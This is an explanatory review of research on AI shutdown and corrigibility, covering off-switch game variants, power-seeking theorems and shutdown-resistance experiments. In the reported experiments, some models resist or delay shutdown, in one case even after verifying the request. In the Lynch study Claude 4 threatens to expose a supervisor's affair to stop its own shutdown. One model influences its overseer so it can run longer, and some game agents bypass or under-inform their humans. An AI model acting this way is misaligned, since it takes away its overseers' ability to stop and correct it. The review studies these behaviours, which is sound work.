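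The assistant is sensible to ignore her if its prior is right and she really is 90% likely to want the hotel. If the prior is badly wrong, the same reasoning leads it to overrule her for no good reason. The off-switch game was attractive partly because designers did not have to write down the correct reward function. When a person's answers can mislead, designers have to supply a good enough prior instead, which may be no easier.

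### Changing the game

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, relaxed three assumptions of the off-switch game in turn.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −5 and the other worth 5. It proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. In a game with one round, it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for the moment and propose the other action next. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". If the human orders a shutdown even though "wait" is available, the robot can infer that none of its actions is worth taking, so it has no reason to disobey.

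Longer games also involve longer plans, which people find harder to judge. As the human makes more mistakes, the robot has more reason to overrule her. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about small, simple steps. But this requires many questions, and their third change is to add a penalty for each one. The robot's best policy is then to skip some questions and act without giving her a chance to stop it.

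In these examples, the robot's beliefs are correct. It knows how long the game lasts, how often the human makes mistakes and how much asking a question lowers the payoff. The designer would be the one making a mistake if they trusted the robot in a longer game because of a proof about one short game.

Freedman and Gleave also found some reassurance. Their disobedient robots usually paused or behaved cautiously and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected, so corrigibility might "fail gracefully". A commenter on the post argued that they should have concentrated on misspecification, because human irrationality causes little trouble if the robot models it exactly, while a robot with the wrong model can go badly wrong. One of the post's authors agreed that the problem was severe and thought errors in models of people couldn't be eliminated without fully simulating human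 minds. Carey's examples support the commenter, since the faulty agent carries on after an order to shut down and causes the loss of 50.

### How far the repairs reach

The simulations with missing features suggest one possible repair, giving the agent a wider prior so that it considers more possibilities. This could work very well against Carey's sign error. Suppose the faulty agent gives the correct reward function a probability of just 1%, and thinks the human gives a random order 1% of the time. If the faulty function were true, the human would order a shutdown only by accident, about once in 300 times. If the correct function were true and the risky option were bad, she would order one about 99% of the time. After a shutdown order, the agent therefore raises its probability that continuing would cause a loss of 50, from 0.5% to about 60%. It now expects continuing to be worth about −19,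 so it shuts down.

With a probability of zero instead of 1%, no number of orders would have changed its mind. A wider prior therefore accounts for missing features and programming errors only if the agent considers the correct version possible. As Carey notes, an agent can't feasibly reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. A larger set of possibilities also requires people to supply more information before the agent becomes useful.

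Even a wide prior needs some assumption about how behaviour reveals values. Filan asked whether an AI could tell an irrational overseer from one who knew something the AI didn't, and Hadfield-Menell answered that in at least some cases it couldn't. For instance, a pattern of brain activity might reliably predict what someone will do next, but the pattern could be the anticipation of ice cream or the trigger for an unwanted tic. More observations of the same kind won't show which.

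Another repair is to make the agent's uncertainty accurate, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advised, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports their advice with a model in which a robot estimates a human's preferences from what she communicates. When she makes mistakes, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems with machine learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

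Accurate uncertainty prevents overconfidence, but it wouldn't have helped Carey's faulty agent. That agent correctly believes that the two possible situations are equally likely, but it misjudges the value of one of them. The signalling game also assumes that the human and the robot both know the prior, which the paper's conclusion describes as unlikely in real applications.

Carey's preferred repair relies less on the agent's beliefs. It is a shutdown module small and simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, so that it works even if they have made large errors elsewhere. The rest of the system would have to meet three requirements, even with a wrong prior, reward function or set of actions:

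- The module can override the system's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
- The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The system has some small incentive to keep it.

A module like this would cover the widest range of errors, including ones nobody anticipated. Carey considers it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within an assistance game, which would combine the two traditions, but doesn't construct one.

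The second requirement is the hardest, because it is close to the second of the original desiderata and now has to hold for agents whose beliefs and goals may be wrong in unknown ways. The hard-coded override in Carey's games met the first requirement, but the faulty agent still avoided it once it had another route. *Corrigibility Transformation*, whose construction applies to any goal, objects that the off-switch result needs an agent already trying to serve a human, which is itself an unsolved problem. Whichever approach engineers take, verifying the module's code would show that the module responds correctly to a command, but not that the rest of the agent will let the command reach it.

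## Does deference survive when human and machine know different things?

A machine that has correct beliefs and wants exactly what its human wants can still have a reason to bypass her if each of them knows something the other doesn't. Carey's faulty agent, by contrast, ignored shutdown orders because its reward function was wrong. The original off-switch game leaves out differences in knowledge of this kind, because the human knows exactly what the action is worth and the machine has nothing to tell her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless expected their qualitative results "to generalize".

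### The partially observable off-switch game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the original game so that the human and the machine each see only part of the state of the world. Stuart Russell co-wrote both papers, and the new one appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. The moves are the same as before, the two players still share one payoff, asking does not reduce that payoff, and the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal pair of policies, the two rules of behaviour that together give the highest expected payoff.

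In the paper's main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and it knows which, but she doesn't. All four combinations of operating system and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
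|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

But when the assistant has legacy code, her sensible rule gives the wrong answer on both versions. She blocks code worth 3 and allows code worth −1. The assistant's options are then worth:

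- Wait: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5
- Act: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1
- Switch itself off: 0

The assistant therefore runs legacy code without asking. With modern code, her rule is right on both versions, so waiting is worth 2.5 and the assistant waits. This pair of policies has the highest possible expected payoff, 1.75.

The human reasons perfectly from what she knows, but to an assistant that knows more about the code, her decisions can look as unreliable as those of someone who makes mistakes.

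Garber and colleagues also prove results for two extremes. If the machine knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the machine always waits, even if the human is far from knowing everything. The original game is an example of this case. If the human knows nothing useful that the machine doesn't, there is an optimal pair in which the machine never waits.

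### Why informing the human can backfire

Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more or the machine less can reduce deference, although a designer might expect either step to increase it.

Suppose now that the human's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
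| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, she allows the code on 2.0 and blocks it otherwise. The assistant always waits, and the expected payoff is 1.

If she can see the full number, she also allows the code on 1.1, because code B would gain more there than code A would lose. This makes her a better judge of code B but a worse judge of code A. With code A, waiting is now worth (0 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1/3, while acting is worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. If the assistant still always waited, the expected payoff would be 7/6, so half of the improvement from informing her requires no loss of deference.

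Telling the machine less can make it defer less, because it may no longer distinguish cases where it should ask from cases where it should act. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant that can tell whether a program has "few", "some" or "many" bugs asks before fixing them unless there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

### Limited communication

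The file problem disappears if the assistant can tell the human which code it has. She then allows only compatible code, the assistant always waits, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, if the machine can communicate everything it observes, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits.

A limited channel can have the opposite effect. In the example used in Garber and colleagues' proof, always waiting does exactly as well as the policy they call optimal, given the numbers they print. A small change to one payoff breaks the tie. In an adapted version, an assistant is about to send one of three documents to one of four clients, and all combinations are equally likely. The assistant knows the document and the human knows the client.

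| | First report | Second report | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Client 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Client 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Client 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

What the assistant does depends on how many different messages it can send:

- With no messages, it always waits. The human approves only documents for client 4, and the expected payoff is 60/12 = 5.
- With two possible messages, it uses them to say which report it has, and sends the newsletter without asking. The expected payoff is 79/12, or about 6.6.
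- With three possible messages, it names the document and always waits. The expected payoff is 83/12, or about 6.9.

With two messages, an assistant that always waited would have to use the same message for the newsletter and one of the reports, lowering the total from 79 to 78. The assistant therefore bypasses the human to avoid this small loss. Garber and colleagues make the newsletter's counterpart more common and show that one extra message can take a machine from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

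A human can also learn something from the machine's decision to wait. In the file example, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern, but the examples with version numbers and bugs still hold if she ignores this clue. When a human ignores such clues, the machine can also have a reason to keep her less informed. In one example, the expected payoff is 1/3 if she has detailed information and 1/2 if she has less, so a machine that could choose what to show her would do better by showing her less.

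Garber and colleagues argue that a machine can be objectionable even if it bypasses the human only when this raises her expected payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. Even if it did, the assistant would still fail the 2015 desiderata, because it has an incentive to avoid her veto. In practice, someone who sees the assistant run legacy code without asking also can't tell whether it knew better or had the wrong goal.

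The examples show that these effects are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they occur in practice. They also prove that finding an optimal pair of policies is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Real people and machines may therefore behave quite differently from the optimal pair.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game*, which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford first released in October 2025, extends the off-switch game to many steps. It adds a control layer to a trained system that no longer changes. At each step, the system proposes an action. The machine's side of the control layer chooses to play (go ahead) or ask, while the human chooses to trust or oversee. If the machine asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise the action goes ahead. She can't stop a machine that plays, so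 safety depends on the machine having a reason to ask.

Overman and Bayati's main theorem assumes a potential game, in which each player's value is the sum of a shared quantity, called the potential, and a remainder that the player's own policy can't change. So when the machine changes its policy, its value changes by the same amount as the potential. The human's value changes by that amount plus any change in her remainder, which the machine's policy can affect.

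The theorem also assumes an "ask-burden" condition, that the human's remainder does not fall when the machine switches from asking to playing. Under these two assumptions, if a switch to playing doesn't make the machine worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either.

Suppose the switch raises the machine's value by 3, so the potential also rises by 3. If the human's remainder rises by 1 because she avoids an interruption, she gains 4. If her remainder fell by 5 because the machine had stopped consulting her about something important, she would lose 2. The ask-burden condition rules out the second case.

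That condition amounts to assuming that the human gains at least as much as the machine does, because the change in her remainder is her gain minus the machine's gain. The theorem's conclusion, that she doesn't lose when the machine gains, follows immediately. If the two share a payoff, the condition always holds, and the theorem means only that a change that is good for one is good for the other. The potential-game assumption is more useful for training, because it guarantees that two players who each keep improving their own policy will end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

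Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications for whoever designs the control layer, and don't expect them to hold naturally. One way to meet them is to train both players on the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The designer needs to specify which actions are unsafe in each state, but doesn't need to know the original system's reward function.

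#### Two experiments

In the first experiment, a simulated agent had learned an efficient route to a goal on a grid. The experimenters then put lava at three places on the route. The simulated overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so each intervention replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. Both players began by intervening about half the time. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero. The intervention rate eventually settled at 28%, and the agent still reached its goal.

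The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks from ToolEmu, a test of how safely language models use software tools. In one task, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Two separately trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the machine and the human. Asking and overseeing each carried a 3-point penalty, and the penalty for a mistake at a risky step was usually far larger.

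Over ten training runs, the machine learned to ask at about 99% of risky steps and 4% of safe ones. The simulated human learned to oversee almost all risky steps and about 3% of safe ones. On 30 tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4.

These are good results for learning when to ask. But oversight always prevented the violation at a risky step, both models' prompts included instructions to be cautious when a task was risky or ambiguous, and no real person took part. The two models also received the same description of each situation, so the experiment doesn't test whether deference survives when one side knows more.

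#### Recovering the off-switch game

Overman and Bayati present their game as a generalisation of the off-switch game, with "play" in place of acting and "ask" in place of waiting. If the game has a single step, no charges and shutdown as the only correction, its moves match those of the off-switch game, except that the machine can't switch itself off. But both players see the same state, so the machine can't learn from the human's decision what its action is worth to her, which was the original reason for waiting. It asks instead because her intervention can prevent a penalty. Recovering the original theorem requires giving the human private knowledge again.

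### When a question has to work as a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the machine's choice to play or ask and the human's choice to trust or oversee, but gives each side private information. The human knows her own preferences, and the machine knows how good its proposed action is. The game is a contextual bandit, a repeated decision problem in which each round brings a new situation that earlier actions did not affect, so Tong can solve a single round exactly.

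If the machine has no private information, there is one round, interaction is free and shutdown is the only correction, this becomes the off-switch game without the option of switching itself off. (Tong's own description of the special case removes the human's private information instead, apparently by mistake.)

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors may reveal a broken bracket that its supervisor can't see. To her, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the kind of supervisor who would want a dangerous grab stopped, and a 50% chance that she is the kind who would never prefer to stop it. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100.

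Suppose the robot finds a broken bracket, and both sides understand that it asks only when something is wrong. Asking then prevents a loss of 840 half the time, so it gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320, and the robot asks. In general, it should ask if the probability that the human would want to stop a harmful action is greater than

cost of asking / (harm avoided − cost of overseeing)

Here that is 100/840, or about 12%. The human's initial estimate of the danger doesn't matter, because she learns from the question that the shelf is unsafe.

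Now suppose she treats the question as routine. She values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot proceed. The robot expects this and doesn't give up 100 to ask a question that would change nothing. It grabs the item and probably brings down the stack, even though they share a payoff and the robot knew about the danger. She would have intervened only if her initial estimate of the danger had been above about 34%.

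Tong's main condition for deference is therefore that asking is a credible signal, meaning the human understands what a question implies and changes her decision accordingly. A robot that asked before every grab would give no warning, so this condition is a useful addition to Garber and colleagues' account of waiting as a message.

The failure also depends on the robot being unable to switch itself off. Suppose the second kind of supervisor values even the dangerous grab at 430. Going ahead is then worth 0.5 × (−840) + 0.5 × 430 = −205 on average. A robot that could switch itself off would do so and get 0. It would still do better to ask a question its supervisor understood, which would be worth 0.5 × 430 − 100 = 115.

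Over several rounds, the supervisor can learn about the danger by watching. In the warehouse, any outcome of one dangerous grab would raise her estimate above 34%, but the grab has a 70% chance of toppling a stack. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore the first question, so that she takes the danger into account next time. Tong proves that always asking in dangerous cases beats never asking if the probability that she would want to intervene exceeds the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.9 raises the threshold from about 12% to 13%. The best policy over many rounds is an open problem.

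### A better map and a longer checklist

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' expectation was partly right. In all of Garber and colleagues' examples, the machine still waits if, given what it already knows, the human's decision is a good enough guide to the value of its action. But the human's rationality no longer guarantees that it waits. The machine may also need a way to tell her what it has seen, and she may need to understand why it is asking for her decision.

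Finding these conditions is progress for a research tradition that solves a model and then varies its assumptions. Russell and his colleagues found counterexamples to a natural extension of their own theorem, and each one shows what went wrong. Tong's example also suggests a repair that a company could try, which is to make questions rare and teach supervisors what a question means.

A sceptic can object that engineers must verify every new condition in a real system, and this objection is strong when the condition concerns private information. To check that a machine has told its supervisor everything relevant, an engineer would need an independent way to find out what it knows. Engineers also can't assume that nearly meeting a condition is nearly as good as meeting it, since one extra message made the assistant with the documents less deferential and a second restored its deference.

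Overman and Bayati prove a bound for games in which each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step. In these games, a switch to playing that benefits the machine can lower the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40, while a reward of 1 at every step would total only 100. The guarantee can therefore be very weak even when the players' rewards differ only slightly.

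The conditions need different kinds of checking. A designer can choose the penalty for asking, the messages a machine can send and the training its supervisors receive. But all of Garber and colleagues' and Tong's results also assume that the machine shares the human's payoff, and a designer can't simply choose that.

Another response is to rank deference above the task, as Nayebi's design does, instead of relying on the machine's own reasons to defer. Researchers can then use these games to estimate the lost payoff. In the file example, an assistant that always waits loses 0.75 if it can't communicate, but nothing if it can report which code it has. Better communication could therefore greatly reduce the loss from compulsory deference, provided that the machine also has an incentive to communicate, which Nayebi's truthfulness score doesn't supply.

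## What the proofs say about trained systems

A theorem about agents with certain preferences or beliefs applies to an AI system only if the system has them. Companies build current systems by adjusting a large network by trial and error until it does well on training tasks, not by writing in a utility function. Nobody can yet tell by inspecting the network what preferences it has, or whether it has any stable ones. Applying a theorem to such a system therefore requires a further argument about what training produces.

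*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open, but it leaves learned policies to future work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli point out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They extend the result to any "retargetable" decision procedure, which roughly means one whose choices readily change when its goal is changed. Both results are about most of the goals an agent could have, but training favours some goals over others.

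### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that are consistent with an agent's training. They assume the agent learns a reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal, though not necessarily the one its designers used. In the video game CoinRun, for example, designers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit this training equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

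Suppose a trained agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. None of the states ahead appeared in its training, so the training rewards put no limits on how it values them. Suppose also that it could stay forever in any of three states, and that each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's. Staying in a state is worth ten times that state's reward, while shutting down earns its reward only once.

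Suppose a reward function gives 50 for shutting down and 1, 2 and 3 for the other states. The agent shuts down, because the most it can get by staying on is 10 × 3 = 30. But swapping the 50 with any of the other numbers gives a reward function that fits the training just as well, and under each of these the agent stays on for a total of 500. Each reward function that leads the agent to shut down is therefore matched by three that lead it to avoid shutdown.

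With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, so they conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Their other simplifying assumptions include that the agent learns a goal and that no reward is negative.

Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible. Suppose you come across an unattended pet albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children, but having all these options hardly lowers the chance that you will walk away. You have never been in this situation, but you have learned enough about theft and animals to handle it. Language models also learn general features of situations, and Thorstad argues that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

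This objection succeeds against the figure of n/(n + 1). If training left behaviour in new situations to chance, capable models would fail at nearly every unfamiliar task, and they don't. Even the CoinRun agent applied what it had learned when the coin moved, rather than wandering at random, though it had learned the wrong lesson. The example supports a more modest worry, that an agent could learn "finish the task" when its designers meant "finish the task unless we tell you to stop". Thorstad accepts a concern of this kind, that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, but points out that the theorem doesn't support it.

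*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes a limit on what such theorems can predict. In many situations, no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that agents generally tend to seek power doesn't help predict which one it will choose. This knowledge is more useful when an agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power, but that case is also the hardest to test.

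### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad's criticism of Thornley's First Theorem starts from a narrower problem. People often answer worries about extinction by saying that we could switch off a malfunctioning AI. What matters for this reply is whether designers can build an agent that:

- shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction;
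- doesn't try to prevent such requests in those circumstances;
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thorstad calls this the catastrophic shutdown problem. An agent could resist shutdown in many everyday situations and still meet all three conditions, so a proof that agents often interfere with their shutdown buttons doesn't show that the catastrophic problem is hard.

To explain what the First Theorem leaves out, Thorstad describes a dog that picks something up on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it than not, but given that its owner has asked it to drop it, the dog would rather do so. Thorstad argues that the theorem covers only the first kind of preference, because nobody in its setting has asked the agent to shut down.

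A shutdown request changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks that carrying on is worth 10, except for a 1% chance of a catastrophe worth −500, and that shutting down is worth 0. Carrying on is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9 on average. Suppose the agent also thinks that people would request a shutdown 90% of the time if a catastrophe were coming and 5% of the time otherwise. A request raises its probability of catastrophe from 1% to about 15%, and the value of carrying on falls to about −68, so the agent prefers to shut down. Thorstad notes that this is the reasoning of the off-switch game. It doesn't require the agent to dislike tampering with buttons.

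A request can also change what the agent values. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences won't be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, even if everything else turns out the same. It therefore violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, one of the theorem's six conditions.

Thornley could reply that the request may come too late. In Thorstad's version, the human speaks first and the agent then decides what to do about the button. But a capable agent that expects the request could act before the human makes it, and out of the human's sight.

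In the numerical example, however, the agent has no reason to prevent requests. If it lets them arrive and obeys them, its expected payoff is

0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.10 × 500 = 8.9

which is better than the 4.9 it gets by making sure that nobody can ask. Thorstad's argument therefore covers prevention too, provided that the agent counts the catastrophe as a loss. If the agent doesn't mind the catastrophe, carrying on is worth 10 with or without a request, and the First Theorem applies as before. The disagreement comes down to whether training reliably produces agents that care about the disasters people care about.

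Thornley has two reasons to doubt it. Human preferences are complex, and *The shutdown problem* stresses that even the engineers who oversee training know little about what goes on inside the resulting systems. Thorstad answers that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

#### Training an aversion to resisting

A natural fallback is to train agents to dislike resisting shutdown, whatever else they want. Besides the earlier worries that such an aversion might be too narrow or too weak, Thornley gives four reasons why the training might fail:

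- Engineers might reward the wrong behaviour.
- The agent might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards.
- Nobody can check which lesson it has learned.
- The agent might start working against its trainers partway through.

The first two are more likely because "resisting shutdown" is a complicated idea that depends on human preferences. For example, an agent that avoids an early shutdown is resisting if it does so by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them.

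Thorstad replies that engineers need to train this aversion only if their agents are already disposed to cause catastrophes and to resist requests to stop, which nobody has shown. This is a good answer to someone who uses the First Theorem to predict catastrophe, but a weaker one to an engineer who wants assurance about a particular system, since a lack of evidence that the system is dangerous isn't evidence that it is safe.

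### What models do when asked to stop

Experiments can help show which assumptions fit real models. The most comprehensive one that Thorstad found is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received notice that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

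An added instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over every other one reduced its rate to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to request problems, the models stopped resisting. The models also stopped resisting when told the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. A drive for self-preservation should have increased their resistance in the second case.

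Thorstad concludes that these experiments show shutdown resistance in some models and situations but offer little support for the catastrophic version. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, no model was about to do significant harm, the tasks were all of one kind, and most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from a single model.

#### A larger test from October 2026

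Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, use many more tasks in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They cut off a recording of an AI agent at work, insert a shutdown request and see what a model does next. The model can stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or check a digital signature to verify whether the request comes from its operator. The experiment combined seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for 63,000 tests.

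Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on software repairs, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those based on real developers' conversations with coding agents. On the command-line tasks, Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment without the signature check, and another in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read while working.

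| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

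Without the check, the models that most readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey fake ones. Some non-compliance is therefore reasonable caution about who is asking. On the command-line tasks, 39% of non-compliant responses included a statement that the request was suspicious.

Caution doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. In the tests based on developers' conversations, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had verified the request. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine, then asked for a delay because its finished work was "complete and unsubmitted". After a warning that its budget was nearly used up and it had to stop, it wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly. On the software repairs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, and more of the later responses described the task as nearly finished.

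A model that recognises a test may behave better, so the low rates may make the models look better behaved than they would be in real use. Two other AI systems scored how much the transcripts looked like a test rather than real use, and gave the software and command-line transcripts averages above 0.9. The developers' conversations scored 0.79 after the shutdown exchange, about the same as transcripts of real use.

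### Do the results favour either picture?

The experiments so far don't show whether trained models treat a press of the shutdown button the way Soares and colleagues' fixed-goal agents do, or as evidence that they should stop, like the robot in the off-switch game.

The shutdown script in the maths experiment was due to run whether or not solving more problems was a good idea, and the models had no reason to think otherwise. A fixed-goal agent would resist shutdown to finish the problems. The off-switch robot would also resist, because this shutdown, like a switch that operates at random, gives it no information about whether to continue.

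Rajamanoharan and Nanda's second result seems to fit the off-switch game better, since the models complied when given a reason for shutting down. But in their first result, a clearer instruction alone worked just as well, though it gave the models no evidence about whether stopping was a good idea. The simplest explanation of both results is that the models were trying to follow instructions that seemed to conflict, which neither formal account was designed to describe.

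The signature check is similarly inconclusive. It lowered non-compliance for most models, as the off-switch game predicts for more reliable requests, but a model trained simply to obey its operator would show the same pattern. A model that refuses a verified request may have a fixed goal, or it may resemble a robot in the off-switch game that is confident its work is good and thinks the human is mistaken. Cancelling the task produced the least non-compliance in all three sets of tests. Both explanations can account for this, because finishing cancelled work achieves little.

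Biyani and colleagues' tests also start too late to be conclusive. The researchers acknowledge that a model would score as perfectly compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. Their models also pursued only goals that came with the task, so the tests don't show what a model would do with a bad goal it had learned in training.

An experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), which Thorstad also describes, does concern prevention. Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is the kind of behaviour Soares and colleagues feared, and it shows that some trained models will try to prevent a shutdown. But one scenario isn't enough to tell whether the model had a fixed goal or had concluded that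 the supervisor was wrong.

A better test would keep the task the same and vary what a shutdown reveals. In one version, a supervisor inspects the work and then decides whether to stop the model. In the other, a timer stops the model at random, just as often as the supervisor would. The model could interfere in both. An off-switch robot would leave the supervisor alone but disable the timer if doing so were easy enough, while a fixed-goal agent would treat the two alike.

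### Training agents not to mind when they stop

Researchers can try to train new models to meet a theorem's conditions, instead of asking which theorem describes existing ones. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. This is attractive in practice mainly because engineers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasted, but not whether an agent manipulated somebody.

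Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, developed a reward scheme for this and tested it on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. An agent normally shuts down after a set number of moves, but can delay this by stepping on a button. It plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds. Each round's reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (coins collected / most coins available for that length)

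The round number is i, the number of possible lengths is k, the number of times the agent has already chosen this length is a, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, the first factor is 0.9² = 0.81 if it chooses the long one again and 0.9⁻² = 1.23 if it switches. The agent does best by varying the length, and since it can't remember its earlier choices, it has to choose at random. The second factor rewards it for collecting as many coins as possible in the time it has chosen.

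Two scores measure the outcome:

- *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
- *Usefulness* is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, counting only coins it could have reached in the length it chose.

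Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy maximising this reward over more than one round gets the highest possible score on both measures. Their simple agents learned to do well on both, but only on one grid.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. With two standard training algorithms, agents trained on ordinary rewards scored 0 for neutrality and 0.67 and 0.64 for usefulness. Agents trained with the new scheme scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms. On the training grids, however, the ordinary agents were more useful. The new agents' higher usefulness on the test grids surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that choosing at random kept these agents from overfitting to the training grids.

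They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. On 1,000 new prompts, it always picked the best option for the length it chose, taking the short length 564 times and the long one 436 times. In a separate test, the model could run for longer by influencing a human overseer. An ordinary version did so 91% of the time and the retrained version 47% of the time. The drop is large, but 47% is roughly what a model would score by choosing at random, and a neutral agent should have refused every time.

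#### From choosing lengths to leaving shutdown alone

A later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a more convincing test on two larger language models. In one prompt, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor and can spend some of its time changing when it is likely to shut down.

| | Leave shutdown alone | Influence shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Score if shutdown is early | 4 (probability 0.6) | 3 (probability 0.3) |
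| Score if shutdown is late | 9 (probability 0.4) | 8 (probability 0.7) |
| Expected score | 6.0 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score influences the shutdown, but a neutral one doesn't, because interfering loses it a point whether shutdown is early or late. Training had included only choices with guaranteed outcomes, so the models had to generalise to choices involving probabilities.

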